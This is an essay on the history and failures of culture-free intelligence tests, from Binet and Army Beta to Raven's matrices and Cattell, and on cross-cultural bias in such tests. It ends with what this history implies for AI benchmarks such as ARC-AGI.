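# What failed attempts at culture-free intelligence tests teach about evaluating AI capabilities and values

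## How psychologists tried to build an intelligence test free of culture

A culture-free intelligence test is one whose scores would not depend on the taker's upbringing, language or schooling. Psychologists in Europe and the United States spent much of the first half of the twentieth century trying to build one. They replaced words with pictures, then pictures of things with abstract shapes, and they gave instructions by gesture or worked example. These attempts failed, and people with different upbringings still got different scores. Many test makers then settled for the weaker aim of a culture-fair (or culture-reduced) test, which uses only material that its makers think is equally familiar to everyone who takes it.

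People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of this problem. They compare AI systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks consist of puzzles that supposedly need no prior knowledge. Researchers also give language models questionnaires about personality and values that psychologists wrote for people. In each case, researchers use a score to infer a quality that nobody can observe directly, and intelligence testers learned over several decades how such inferences go wrong.

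Psychologists call an unobserved quality, such as reasoning ability or honesty, a construct. Validity is how far evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a test's scores, so a test can have good validity for one purpose and poor validity for another. A vocabulary test may be decent evidence of how much a child has read but poor evidence of how quickly that child would learn chess. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general threats to validity, which *Translation method is validity evidence for construct equivalence* applies to translated health questionnaires. A test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). The builders of culture-free tests worried mostly about irrelevant variance. They wanted to remove the effects of vocabulary and schooling on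 scores, but whenever they cut something from a test, they risked no longer measuring part of intelligence.

### Binet's method

Tests that require almost no knowledge are older than the modern intelligence test. In England at the end of the nineteenth century, Francis Galton believed that fast mental processing was central to intelligence, so he measured things such as how quickly people reacted to a pure tone. According to the psychologist Michael Cole in *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing*, Galton found differences among Englishmen but could not connect them with scientific excellence, musical ability or the other things that interested him, so his tests were of no use even though they required very little knowledge.

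The method that caught on was developed for the public schools of Paris. In 1904 they had to pick out, by individual examination, the children whom officials of the time classed as mentally defective, but they had no agreed way to do it. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon supplied one in 1905 and revised it in 1908 and 1911. By Cole's account, Binet and his colleagues watched lessons, looked through textbooks and talked to teachers. They drew up a large set of short tasks resembling schoolwork and tried them on children of different ages. An item suited an age if about half the children of that age could solve it. They kept only the items that separated older from younger children. An examiner could then give these items to a new child and see the age at which ordinary children did about as well.

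A test's norm group is the set of people whose results provide the scale for interpreting other scores. Binet and Simon's norm group was very small, with ten children for each age from three to six and fifteen for each age from seven to twelve, all of them average pupils in public schools. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1915), the English translation of the 1911 version, lists the items by age. A five-year-old copies a square and counts four pennies. A seven-year-old works out the value of nine sous (small French coins), three of which are double sous. An eight-year-old gives the day and the date. A nine-year-old names the months, gives change from twenty sous and recognises every coin in the French currency.

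Some of these items are plainly local, and a clever nine-year-old from Leeds would have failed the question about sous. But the selection rule also ties the scale to one society, though less obviously. Between seven and nine, children get better at whatever the adults around them teach at that age. A skill that every child has by four does not separate older pupils from younger ones, and neither does a skill that nobody around them practises. The rule therefore tends to fill a test with skills that one society passes on to its children gradually. Even copying a diamond, which isn't a particularly French skill, was placed at age six because that is when children in Paris could do it.

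Binet (1905) wrote in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* that the aim was to separate natural intelligence from instruction. Examiners were to treat the child as unable to read or write, and the tests bore mainly on judgment, which Binet defined as good sense and the ability to adapt to circumstances. He believed that the 1905 tests disregarded acquired information completely, which is hard to reconcile with the coins and months in the later list. He was more modest about the results, claiming that they ranked children well enough for practical use but did not measure intelligence as one measures a length.

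When other psychologists used the scale elsewhere, the results varied with place and social class. *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?*, a 1920s article by the Belgian doctor Decroly, reports many of these results. Decroly tested 45 children from comfortable homes, and 39 of them were between one and three years ahead of the Paris children. Eighty pupils at a public elementary school in Brussels were on average a year behind. Poor children in Moscow were two years behind the Paris children, and middle-class children in Petrograd were two years ahead.

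Cyril Burt, a psychologist in London, ranked the items by difficulty separately for richer and poorer children. Richer children found vocabulary, school knowledge and verbal memory relatively easy, while poorer children did relatively well with money, weights, drawing, errands and spotting absurdities. The size of the gap between the classes therefore depended partly on which items the test-makers chose. Decroly thought that heredity and education both contributed to the gap, but that a mostly verbal test also favoured children from homes where people talked more. He proposed adding tasks that depended less on language, such as putting pictures in order or opening puzzle boxes.

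### The Army's test without words

The United States Army tried the idea during the First World War. The psychologist Robert Yerkes and his colleagues worked out the scheme between May and July 1917, according to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*. Recruits who could read took a written examination, Army Alpha, and those who could not read, or who failed Alpha, took a pictorial one, Army Beta. Those who failed Beta were supposed to see an examiner individually. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that 483,469 men took Beta between April 1918 and January 1919.

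Examiners explained the tasks mostly in pantomime, with a few simple commands. The test had seven subtests, none longer than three minutes. The men traced paths through mazes, counted cubes in drawings, continued patterns of X's and O's, replaced digits with symbols from a key, checked whether pairs of numbers matched, and showed how given shapes fit together into a square. In the remaining subtest, picture completion, they drew in the important part missing from each of twenty drawings. The psychologists reasoned that a man who had never learned to read could still notice, for example, that a pig had no tail.

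Gould, writing in the late twentieth century, found this absurd. Other drawings lacked a tennis net, a diamond on a playing card or the horn of a phonograph, and Gould thought them full of cultural bias. Warne and colleagues answer that illiterate men often came from the countryside and had surely seen pigs. They add, rightly, that nobody can settle how an item works by looking at it. (It is also true that a reply about pigs does nothing for the tennis net.)

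Their statistical evidence is better. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores agree perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation. Beta scores correlated at 0.81 with Alpha scores and at 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet, the American revision of Binet's scale. Beta therefore ranked men much as the verbal tests did, as one would hope if all three measured intelligence. But Beta scores still rose with schooling. Within groups of similar background, their median correlation with years of education was 0.55, against 0.65 for Alpha. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States also scored higher. The Army psychologists left open whether these men had learned something useful for the test or whether the more successful immigrants had stayed. Language may have mattered less than Gould supposed, since among white men with eight years of school, the foreign-born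 scored only 1.9 points lower than the native-born on a scale of 118, and among those with four years they scored slightly higher.

### Raven's matrices

A picture of a phonograph is a fair test item only for people who have seen one, so in the 1930s test makers turned to abstract figures. They justified this with the work of the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who had studied how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical factor that accounts for this tendency is called g. If every mental test draws on g to some degree, testers are free to choose their material, and geometric patterns look fairer than vocabulary.

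John Raven, who worked for an institution in Colchester, England, took this route. In *Matrix Tests*, Raven (1940) objected that nobody could say exactly what tests like Binet's measured, or be sure that the people tested had had equal chances to pick up the general information. Raven wanted to measure what Spearman called eduction, which means seeing how things are related and working out from the relation what else must be there.

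In a matrix item, the test-taker sees a design with a piece missing and picks the right piece from several below it. A simple item might have a plain circle at the top left, a circle with a cross in it at the top right, a plain square at the bottom left and a gap at the bottom right. A test-taker who sees that moving from left to right adds a cross will choose the square with a cross. Raven's published series, Progressive Matrices, had sixty items in five sets of twelve. Each set began with nearly self-evident items and got harder. Raven relied on this order to teach test-takers what to do, so the psychologist hardly had to speak, and test-takers could answer by pointing. The psychologist then compared each score with those of other people of the same age. People who beat 95 per cent of their age group were placed in the top class.

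Raven gave a standardized series of sixty matrices and the Terman-Merrill revision of Binet's scale to 131 children at a child guidance clinic. The two tests mostly agreed, but for eight children the results differed by more than one class. Three of them had IQs above 130 on the Binet scale but only average matrix scores; all three spoke very fluently and had failed at secondary school. Four others had superior matrix scores and Binet IQs between 90 and 109. One of these four was the sort of child for whom people wanted a culture-free test, a boy whose mother had kept him shut in a bedroom and out of school, hoping to have him classed as subnormal and sent away.

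Raven concluded from results like these that the matrices were independent of language and training. A handful of case notes is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The notes make it plausible that the matrices depended less on schooling than the Binet scale did, but they cannot rule out that schooling affected both. Raven also reported that the matrix scores of 24 university students had little to do with their academic attainments, but these students all scored within a narrow, high range, which keeps a correlation low whatever the test measures. Researchers went on to study how people solve matrices and what they need to have learned first.

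### Cattell's equation and his two kinds of intelligence

Raymond Cattell was clearer than anybody about what a culture-free test would have to remove. His first version, which he described in 1940, had seven subtests without words, and worked examples took the place of verbal instructions. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reproduces the equation in which Cattell and two colleagues set out what goes into a person's performance P on an intelligence test:

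P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

G is the inborn part of general ability, and dG is the part that a person's environment has developed. The term c is how close the person's training and experience are to the culture in which the test is expressed, and t is their familiarity with tests and test situations. The term f covers passing fluctuations in the ability itself, and fv covers those in the will and interest to use it. The term e is chance error, and K covers special abilities.

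Upbringing enters Cattell's equation twice, through c and through dG. A tester who chooses the material well may be able to make c and t the same for everyone, but no choice of puzzles removes dG. If two groups take a test on which c and t are equal, and fluctuations, error and special abilities average out, the gap between the groups is the difference in G plus the difference in dG. The scores alone don't show how much each contributes. By Cattell's equation, then, a perfectly fair choice of material makes a test culture-fair, but the test would be strictly culture-free only if environment had no effect on the ability itself.

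Cattell and his colleagues compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests. They ranked the Arthur Performance Test as the most culture-free, followed by Cattell's own test, the Terman-Merrill version of Binet's scale, and an arithmetic test. They evidently treated freedom from culture as a matter of degree, although the name "culture-free" suggests that a test has no cultural influence at all.

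In 1943 Cattell added a theory of what the wordless tests were measuring. Fluid intelligence is the ability to see relations in any material, and so to solve new problems. In Cattell's account, it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, which he described as habits of discrimination in a particular field that fluid ability first built up and that no longer need fresh insight. He thought most intelligence tests measure a mixture of the two, with fluid ability predominating in children and adults' best performances depending mainly on crystallized ability.

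Brown argues from the men's letters that much of this came from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, and that Cattell adopted and renamed Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Hebb had developed these ideas by testing brain surgery patients. He tested four patients whose left frontal lobe had been removed and found no sign that their Binet IQs had fallen. Another patient, who had lost part of the right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests and below average on most nonverbal tests. Hebb decided that a single score was useless for such patients, while Cattell was still looking for a single score free of environmental influence.

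The distinction made the wordless test easier to defend, because it now had to measure only fluid intelligence rather than all of intelligence. But it isn't always obvious which kind of intelligence a problem requires. John Horn, a student of Cattell's, gave this example: a hospital has 100 patients, an even number of them are one-legged and wearing a shoe, and half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are there? A pupil who knows algebra writes an equation. A younger child may notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, like the one-legged ones, and say 100. Both give the same answer, so the answer sheet doesn't show that the question tested learned technique in one child and fresh reasoning in the other.

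Cattell published a new version in 1949, with "Culture Free" still on the handbook. Later editions were called the Culture Fair Intelligence Test. The test's two upper scales have four kinds of item: continuing a series of drawings, finding the odd one out, completing a matrix, and "conditions". In a conditions item, the test taker might see a dot that lies inside a circle but outside a square, and has to find the one design among several where a dot could be placed in the same way. Cattell chose this task because almost nobody learns it at school.

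### The Davis-Eells Games

Allison Davis, Kenneth Eells and others at the University of Chicago were concerned instead with American children from rich and poor homes, who mostly spoke the same language and went to the same kinds of school. They looked for content that all these children shared, rather than stripping content out. The result was the Davis-Eells Test of General Intelligence or Problem Solving Ability, or Davis-Eells Games for short, which the World Book Company published in 1953 (Caporale, 1955, *Intelligence of Elementary Level Children of Differing Socio-Economic Status*). Its items were cartoons of everyday situations, and the examiner asked questions about them aloud so that children did not have to read. If poor children did badly on ordinary tests because of bookish wording and unfamiliar subjects, they should have caught up on this one.

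*A comparison of Davis-Eells and Kuhlmann-Finch scores of children* tested 194 children from homes of high social and economic status and 200 from homes of low status in three cities. Each child took both the Davis-Eells test and the Kuhlmann-Finch, an ordinary group intelligence test. The results did not support the claim that the Davis-Eells items were culturally fairer than those of other group tests.

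The researchers saw that this can be read in two ways. Davis and Eells assumed that children of different classes hardly differ on average in inborn ability, which would make any large gap in scores a fault in the test. The researchers doubted that assumption, and without it a gap might be real, a fault in the test, or some of each. In terms of Cattell's equation, Davis and Eells had set the difference in G at about zero. Even then, a gap might come from dG, since poverty can hold back an ability as well as hide it. Group averages cannot be used to tell which reading is right, and much of the later argument about test bias returns to this problem.

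### Three kinds of bias

Cross-cultural psychologists, notably Fons van de Vijver, later distinguished three ways a comparison between groups can be unfair. The older tests provide examples of all three.

Construct bias means that the quality being measured differs between groups, or that it is associated with different behaviour in each. *What cultural values determine student self-efficacy?* gives the example that patients in different cultures have different ideas of what makes a good nurse, so a questionnaire developed in one culture may measure something else in another. Intelligence tests would have the same problem if some society considered skill in dealing with people the main part of intelligence.

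Method bias occurs when the method of testing favours one group. An examiner and a child may misunderstand each other, or only one group may be used to pencils and time limits. An officer who had given Army Beta remembered that men who had never held a pencil worked with intense effort. Cattell's t, familiarity with test situations, is another source of method bias.

Item bias means that individual questions favour one group. *Bias in dyslexia screening in a Dutch multicultural population* gives the example "Who was the first president of the United States?", which is harder for an immigrant child from Paraguay than for a child of European descent who grew up in America. Item bias is the easiest of the three to find and repair. A test maker can drop the question about the president, or the one about the sous, and keep the rest. Removing words and facts from a test mainly addresses item bias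 and the part of method bias that comes from language, and does nothing about construct bias.

### What people mean when they say that the project failed

Critics make four separate charges, and a test can be guilty of one and innocent of another.

The most common objection is that group differences remained. Given the equation above, those differences prove that a test is not culture-free only if we already know that the groups do not differ in the ability itself, whether by birth or by development. They do count against the stronger claims made for these tests. Anyone who promises that upbringing will make no difference has to explain why Beta scores still correlated with years of schooling.

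A more damaging criticism is that the differences between groups were sometimes larger on wordless tests than on verbal ones. If language were a group's main obstacle, removing it should narrow the gap. Where the gap widens, either language was not the main obstacle or the puzzles added a new one, such as requiring people to sort abstract shapes when one group had practised this more.

Critics say that wordless tests predict school results less well than verbal tests do, as one would expect, since schools teach and examine in words. This is a defect for a headmaster choosing pupils, but it may be an advantage for a psychologist looking for able children whom school has missed, because a test that agreed perfectly with school marks would miss them too.

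The last objection is that the goal of a culture-free test makes no sense. Cole calls culture-free intelligence a contradiction in terms. This is a claim about what intelligence is, so better puzzles would not answer it.

Defenders of these tests now seldom call them culture-free. They value them as culture-reduced, and for some people the reduction is large. Raven reported satisfactory results with deaf children and with Spanish refugee children in England, who could not have shown much of their ability on a test in spoken English. Warne and colleagues point out that men who failed Alpha often did much better when they then took Beta. A recruit who could not read was bound to fail a written test however well he reasoned. Beta gave the Army a better idea of what he could do, even though one of its items required knowing that a phonograph has a horn.

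## What a wordless puzzle takes for granted

A test maker can drop the phonograph from a test once someone points out that not everyone has seen one. A habit such as starting at the top left of a page is harder to notice. Where nearly everyone has the habit, it makes nobody fail, so the test maker has no reason to think about it. If people who start somewhere else then take the test, they may score lower for reasons that have little to do with how well they think, which is method bias. Raven's matrices are a good place to look for this bias because psychologists have worked out in some detail how people solve them.

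Researchers still often describe the matrices as free of such bias. *The Contribution of Visual and Auditory Working Memory and Non-Verbal IQ*, a 2023 paper on schoolchildren, calls the children's version culture-free, and *Eye-tracking measures of oculomotor speed and control as markers of cognitive ability*, a 2025 paper on adolescents in Malawi, says it is believed to be culturally and ethnically fair. This matters because some authors have argued that, since wordless tests are fair, ethnic groups that score lower on them must be less intelligent, presumably for genetic reasons. Responding to them in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, Gonthier (2022) accepts that average scores differ but disputes that wordless tests are fair.

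### One puzzle in seven steps

The grid below is a matrix item with words in place of the drawings.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | square, one dot above it | circle, two dots above it | triangle, three dots above it |
| Middle row | circle, one dot inside it | triangle, two dots inside it | square, three dots inside it |
| Bottom row | triangle, one dot below it | square, two dots below it | (missing) |

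The missing piece shows a circle with three dots below it. Every row has one square, one circle and one triangle. The number of dots increases from one to three from left to right. The dots are above the shape in the top row, inside it in the middle row and below it in the bottom row.

Gonthier's account of how people reach such an answer relies on work that the psychologist Patricia Carpenter and two colleagues published in 1990. They combined eye-tracking, people's spoken reports and simulations of the solving process. Gonthier divides the process into seven steps and lists the habits that help at each.

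Solving a puzzle starts with looking at it, and people tend to look in the order they read. Carpenter's solvers usually began at the top left, compared neighbouring cells in pairs along the row, and then moved down, much as people read English. Readers of Arabic and Hebrew tend to scan pictures from right to left, even abstract ones. In the example they would see three dots, then two, then one, and in the bottom row they would reach the gap before the clues. This causes more trouble in other items, such as those in which the right-hand cell is the sum of the two to its left. Gonthier cites reports of people used to reading from right to left who struggled with matrix-like problems or failed them completely, and some testers in Arabic-speaking countries have printed the items in mirror image. People who cannot read may not scan in any regular order, which puts them at a disadvantage because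 people who look over the whole matrix score higher.

The solver then has to separate each cell into its parts. A circle with two dots above it must be treated as a circle and some dots, because the circle follows one rule and the dots follow others. In Ecuador, Anneliese Pontius asked Waodani adults to copy geometric designs. They kept the general form but changed the number of triangles and made lopsided designs symmetrical. In another study, Waodani adults and people from two groups in Indonesia often said their copies were the same as the originals. Gonthier thinks it may not have occurred to people that the inner details mattered, whereas an earlier writer had attributed similar results in Africa to an inability to break up a figure. The evidence is mixed, since some researchers found no such pattern, and in one study Maori men broke up a complex figure more readily than Western participants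 did.

The third step is to note what each part is like: what shape it is, how many dots there are and where they are. Names help here, because the word "triangle" is easier to keep in mind than three lines and the angles between them. When researchers studied the Himba language of Namibia, it had no words for circles, squares or triangles. The Kpelle of Liberia used their word for a triangle for arrowheads, tortoise shells and birds' nests as well. Words for position vary too. Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal Australian language, has no word for "in" and does not distinguish "above" from "on", so the rule about where the dots sit would be awkward to put into words. Its speakers also use compass directions instead of left and right, and for them a quarter turn of the test booklet changes the description of every cell. (The same habit makes them very good at something that no matrix test measures.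 Asked without warning in a closed room, they can point to places hundreds of kilometres away with very little error.)

Next the solver decides which part of one cell corresponds to which part of its neighbour. People mostly match things that have the same name, so the dots are easy. The square is harder because it has to be matched with the circle and the triangle, and the three share only the general category "shape". People who have had geometry lessons put them in that category without noticing that they are making a choice.

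The fifth step is to compare the matched parts, which requires knowing which differences count. Having two dots instead of three counts, but a slightly crooked line does not. In some Mayan and Tamil communities, people treat mirror images of an object as identical even when researchers tell them to treat the images as different, so they could easily miss a rule that depends on flipping a figure.

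The solver can only now find a rule. One dot, two dots, three dots is a progression only to somebody who reads the cells as an ordered series. People have to learn to read pictures this way, and comic strips are good practice. A researcher studying the use of pictures in rural African hospitals found that people without such practice often didn't see that successive pictures showed the same thing at different moments. The solver also has to carry the rule from the top row down to the others, so it helps to see the grid as rows. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield mentions a study of Maya rug weavers in Mexico in which the weavers' use of matrix patterns was related to how much schooling they had.

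Finally, the solver combines the rules, works out what the missing piece should look like and picks it. The most common mistake is to choose a piece that is almost right, such as a circle with three dots inside it. Someone who has had to remember nameless shapes has less memory to spare and is more likely to forget a rule. Some groups also tend to choose particular wrong pieces. One study reported that Aboriginal Australians tended to choose a piece that repeated the cell above the gap, which in the example would be a square with three dots inside. A person can also get the item right without understanding it, by ruling out the pieces that look wrong. The tester sees only the choice, so they cannot tell at which step a solver went wrong.

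### Why Gonthier calls the test verbal

Because solvers use names at so many of these steps, Gonthier calls the matrices highly verbal. This doesn't mean that they need a large vocabulary. Practically every English adult knows the word "square", so knowing it does not help one English adult to outscore another, and a psychologist who tests only English adults will find no sign that it matters. It might matter a good deal in a comparison with people who have no such word. (The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles for AI systems, had a similar problem in deciding what to treat as common knowledge.)

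There is little direct evidence for the claim, as Gonthier admits. The best evidence comes from the psychologist S. H. Irvine, who filmed children in Central Africa working on Raven's matrices and saw many of them talking under their breath. When he asked which language they were using, some said English and some their own, but most used a mixture. Irvine concluded that verbal differences accounted for part of the variation in scores. Carpenter's findings support the claim less than they seem to, because people who have to describe their thinking aloud are bound to use words. Raven's satisfactory results with deaf children also suggest that spoken names are not essential, although deaf children may have signs or written words for the shapes.

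An experiment with leaves shows more clearly what a name can do. The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, a research group to which Michael Cole belonged, describes it in *Culture and Cognitive Development*, a review from the early 1980s. Cole and three colleagues worked with Kpelle farmers, who know the plants of their forest well. They showed each person fourteen leaves, seven from vines and seven from trees, and asked for two groups, correcting mistakes as they went. People who had to say "vine" or "tree" learned very fast. Others had to sort the leaves into exactly the same two groups, but the researchers told them that some leaves belonged to a man called Sumo and the rest to Togba. They learned no faster than people whose two groups mixed vine and tree leaves arbitrarily. All of them presumably knew the difference between a vine and a tree, but it was useful only when somebody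 mentioned it. (American college students teaching in Liberia did not learn the groups at all and had trouble telling one leaf from another.)

We can explain this without saying that thought depends on words. Nothing about Sumo and Togba suggests that one man owns only vines, and a sensible person might not look for a botanical rule behind a question about property. But someone solving a matrix also has to find a relation without any hint about what knowledge will be relevant.

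### What testers saw in the field

In a matrix test, the tester can observe little except the test-taker pointing to an answer, but block tests show more. In Kohs's version, the test-taker is timed while using coloured cubes to reproduce a printed pattern. The tester can see whether someone turns a block the wrong way, ignores its colour or does not know how to begin.

McFie gave a block test to two groups in Uganda, student nurses and technical students. On verbal tests, they worked much as English students did, and they did adequately when asked what two things had in common. They had great trouble with the blocks and with drawing abstract designs from memory. They spent a long time examining the materials before starting, worked slowly, and often turned or inverted the pattern, which lost them many points. A general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since they were training as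 nurses and technicians and coped with verbal abstraction. McFie attributed their difficulty to a childhood with few toys and construction games.

Gustav Jahoda saw something similar with teenagers in Ghana. Many of them at first "clung persistently to a single block", and they often piled the blocks into towers. They also solved mazes much more slowly than English speakers of lower ability. Yet after a lot of practice with Raven's matrices, the same teenagers scored fairly close to an English sample. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use the matrices abroad, but it also suggests that scores from people without practice may be too low. It doesn't show how much too low, because practice can also raise the scores of people already familiar with such puzzles, so the comparison would be even only if the English sample had practised as much.

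Ardila and Moreno (2001), in *Neuropsychological test performance in Aruaco Indians*, tested 20 Aruaco people aged 8 to 30 in the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta in Colombia. They could not complete block designs with a time limit. According to Gonthier, some could not draw anything or arrange the blocks at all, and none could draw a map of the room they were sitting in. Gonthier takes the results as evidence of a specific difficulty with abstract visual material, but the same people were virtually perfect at recognising figures drawn on top of one another, which requires separating a tangle of lines into its parts. They could evidently do something very like the second step of a matrix when the task made sense to them. Ardila and Moreno proposed that both schooling and cultural relevance affected performance, but 20 people of such different ages are too few to separate the two.

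All these explanations came after the results. It is easy to find something in a group's upbringing that would explain either a good or a bad score on a block test. Gonthier mentions a study in which Maori men scored almost one standard deviation above Western participants on such a test, and attributes their advantage to the geometric panels of Maori decorative art. This may well be right, but one could probably have explained a lower score too.

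Robert Serpell avoided the problem by making his predictions first. He compared eight-year-olds in Zambian and English primary schools on four copying tasks, which he chose based on what he knew about the children's play. Both groups had experience of modelling clay, and children everywhere learn by watching other people's hands. English children drew a great deal with pencil and paper, while Zambian children more often bent wire into flat figures. If the Zambian children had a general weakness in perceiving or representing shapes, they should have done worse on all four tasks. Serpell instead predicted that the two groups would copy clay models and hand positions equally well, that the English children would do better at drawing, and that the Zambian children would do better with wire. *Culture and Cognitive Development* reports that the results matched his predictions.

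He also had children do the tasks blindfolded, because another psychologist had suggested that Africans rely less on sight and more on other senses than Europeans do. Both groups did better when they could see. So the difference between the groups depended on the medium, and neither a general weakness nor a different balance of the senses explains why the Zambian children drew less well. A psychologist who had tested only drawing would have underestimated how well Zambian children can represent shapes.

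Serpell's tasks involved copying, but a study with Mano people in Liberia, reported in the same review, suggests that reasoning is also sensitive to the material. Researchers asked Mano adults without schooling and Americans with schooling to sort a set of things and then, if they could, to sort them again by a different feature. With geometric shapes, the Mano had more difficulty than the Americans, as earlier researchers had found. With bowls of different kinds of rice, the Mano switched features and explained their sorting as skilfully as the Americans had with the shapes, while the Americans hesitated and looked bewildered.

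More recent work suggests that an unfamiliar kind of task can matter as well as unfamiliar material. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of executive function, which psychologists define as the deliberate control of one's own behaviour. In these tests, a child might have to sort cards by colour and then by shape, or repeat a list of unrelated words backwards. Neither activity has any purpose beyond following a rule the tester has just made up. The researchers cite an older study in which unschooled Kpelle adults sorted a few cards by colour, shape or number. All of them managed a first sort, but 35 per cent made no second sort and 84 per cent made no third, despite unlimited time and explanations. They were competent farmers who had never had a reason to sort the same cards again.

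Kroupin and colleagues tested 76 children in Britain, 73 Tsimane children in Bolivia with limited schooling, and two groups on the border of Namibia and Angola, 70 children who went to school and 64 who had never been. The rural children with little or no schooling performed very differently from those in good schools, and most differently from the British children. The two border groups are the most useful comparison because they came from the same closely related peoples. But the children who went to school were on average two years older, and families who send a child to school may differ from their neighbours in other ways. It is reasonable to conclude that schooling helps children do arbitrary tasks. It is less clear whether schooling mainly makes such tasks familiar or also strengthens the underlying ability, which is again the choice between c and dG in Cattell's equation.

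### How much of a gap familiarity explains

Suppose one group scores ten points lower than another on Raven's matrices. The field studies make it likely that unfamiliarity can lower scores, but we can't tell from them whether it lowered this group's score by one point, ten or fifteen. If it was fifteen, the group would have scored higher than the other on a fairer test. Gonthier acknowledges that nobody has measured how much it matters that someone has no name for a triangle or has never seen a grid of pictures, and supporters of genetic and cultural explanations will guess differently.

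The most striking cases are also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because many come from remote groups and from tests with blocks or pencils. Jahoda's teenagers had much more trouble with blocks than with matrices, so unfamiliarity may lower block scores a lot and matrix scores only a little. The seven-step account identifies where unfamiliarity could do harm in a matrix, but most of the evidence for the separate habits comes from other tasks. Gonthier suggests testing this directly by tracking people's eyes as they explore a grid, asking them to name the shapes in a cell, and measuring how well they remember abstract shapes and colours. If a group explored the grid just as the English do, named every shape and remembered them all equally well, but still scored lower, familiarity would be a much less convincing explanation.

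Gonthier nevertheless concludes that it is enough to know that cultural differences play some role and might play a large one. This answers people who infer inferior intelligence from a supposedly fair test, because their argument depends on the cultural effect being negligible, which they have not shown. It does not establish that culture accounts for the whole difference.

Gonthier accepts that the effect should be smaller among groups who share a country and a language than among people who have hardly seen a printed page. Black American children, for example, have read comics and know what a triangle is. But Gonthier argues that familiarity is a matter of degree. A child who reads little will scan from left to right less automatically than one who reads every day, and a child with poor schooling will have had less practice with geometric shapes. Either child could know all the test's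 conventions and still be slower to use them. Unschooled people also do worse on visual tests than schooled people from the same culture, and sometimes the difference is greater than on verbal tests.

*Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* (Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli, 2026) analyses the Raven's scores of 1,752 children aged 8 to 11 in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna. All attended free government schools, as about two thirds of Indian pupils do. The publisher's Indian norms came from 338 children at private schools, and 94.1 per cent of their parents had at least a diploma. By these norms, 78.5 per cent of the government-school children were in the bottom tenth, with an IQ of 80 or lower. A teacher who relied on these norms would have concluded that most of the class had serious intellectual difficulties.

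Vogelzang and colleagues drew up new norms from the government-school children's own scores. The new norms correct an absurd scale and give teachers a better way to find children who are behind their classmates, but they don't explain why the raw scores were low. The two samples differed in family income, parents' education and the language of their schools, among other things, and these can affect both how familiar a child is with puzzles and how well the child reasons. The researchers say that lower scores outside the rich Western countries in no way indicate innate difficulty with visual reasoning, which may be true, but new norms cannot show it.

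A study in Toronto comes closer to separating the possibilities, because its two groups had the same median length of schooling, 14 years, and had done similar kinds of work. Statucka and Cohn (2019), in *Origins Matter*, compared 415 patients with advanced Parkinson's disease, of whom 248 were born in Canada, the United States or Britain and 167 elsewhere. The median score on a matrix test was 18 for the first group and 13 for the second, and 25.6 per cent of the patients born elsewhere scored low enough to count as impaired, against 6.9 per cent of the others. They also did worse at matching the angles of lines and recognising objects from silhouettes. On remembering a list of words, the groups did not differ significantly. The usual advice to give immigrants wordless tests would have made these patients look worse. (It isn't a simple case of visual against verbal, though. The immigrants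 were also slower to list animals and boys' names, and were about as good as the others at recognising a complex figure they had seen before.)

More of the immigrants met the criteria for cognitive decline on test scores alone, but the clinicians, who had also interviewed the patients, did not diagnose it significantly more often in either group. Relying on test scores alone could have serious consequences, since doctors may refuse brain surgery for Parkinson's disease to a patient with severe cognitive impairment.

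The immigrants in this study had lived in Canada for a median of 27 years, which is hard to square with a simple account of familiarity. If unfamiliar pictures were the trouble, people who had been there longer should have done better, but Statucka and Cohn found no significant relation between years in Canada and scores on the tests that showed a gap. Perhaps the relevant habits form in childhood and change little afterwards, which is the sort of explanation Statucka and Cohn favour. In their statistical model, an index of health, schooling and living standards in a patient's country at the time of birth accounted for the gap in matrix scores. But the index was so much higher for patients born in the three English-speaking countries that it was nearly equivalent to group membership. It also combines things that could make puzzles unfamiliar, such as poor schools, with things that could harm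 the ability itself, such as poor health in infancy. The equal memory scores make a general weakness unlikely, but they do not rule out a real difference in visual reasoning.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between generations. In discussing Raven's test, Vogelzang and colleagues write that intelligence test scores have risen by about three points a decade on average, a rise known as the Flynn effect. A person can therefore look cleverer simply by being compared with an older norm group. Greenfield argues that computers and spreadsheets have made grids much more common in everyday life. If so, some of the rise on matrix tests could come from familiarity with the format, but it is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

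## Puzzles meant to need no prior knowledge, given to AI

Pupils differ in how many grids and triangles they have seen, but hardly anyone has practised on a million matrices before taking Raven's test. Developers can train an AI system on that many by generating the puzzles by computer, and then announce a high score. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, warned that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a particular task. The skill is then poor evidence of how the system would cope with a different task.

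François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a set of coloured-grid puzzles as a remedy. The first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can learn whatever a person can. ARC-AGI is the closest thing in AI to a culture-fair test, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) uses the old term, describing it as a "culture-fair" test that puts human and machine intelligence on an equal footing.

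### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chess skill is decent evidence of intelligence in a person, because they must have learned the game, and the general ability that helped them learn it would have helped with other things too. It is poor evidence of intelligence in a program, because the programmers may have supplied the intelligence. For Chollet, intelligence lies in the process of acquiring a skill, and the finished chess program is a product of that process.

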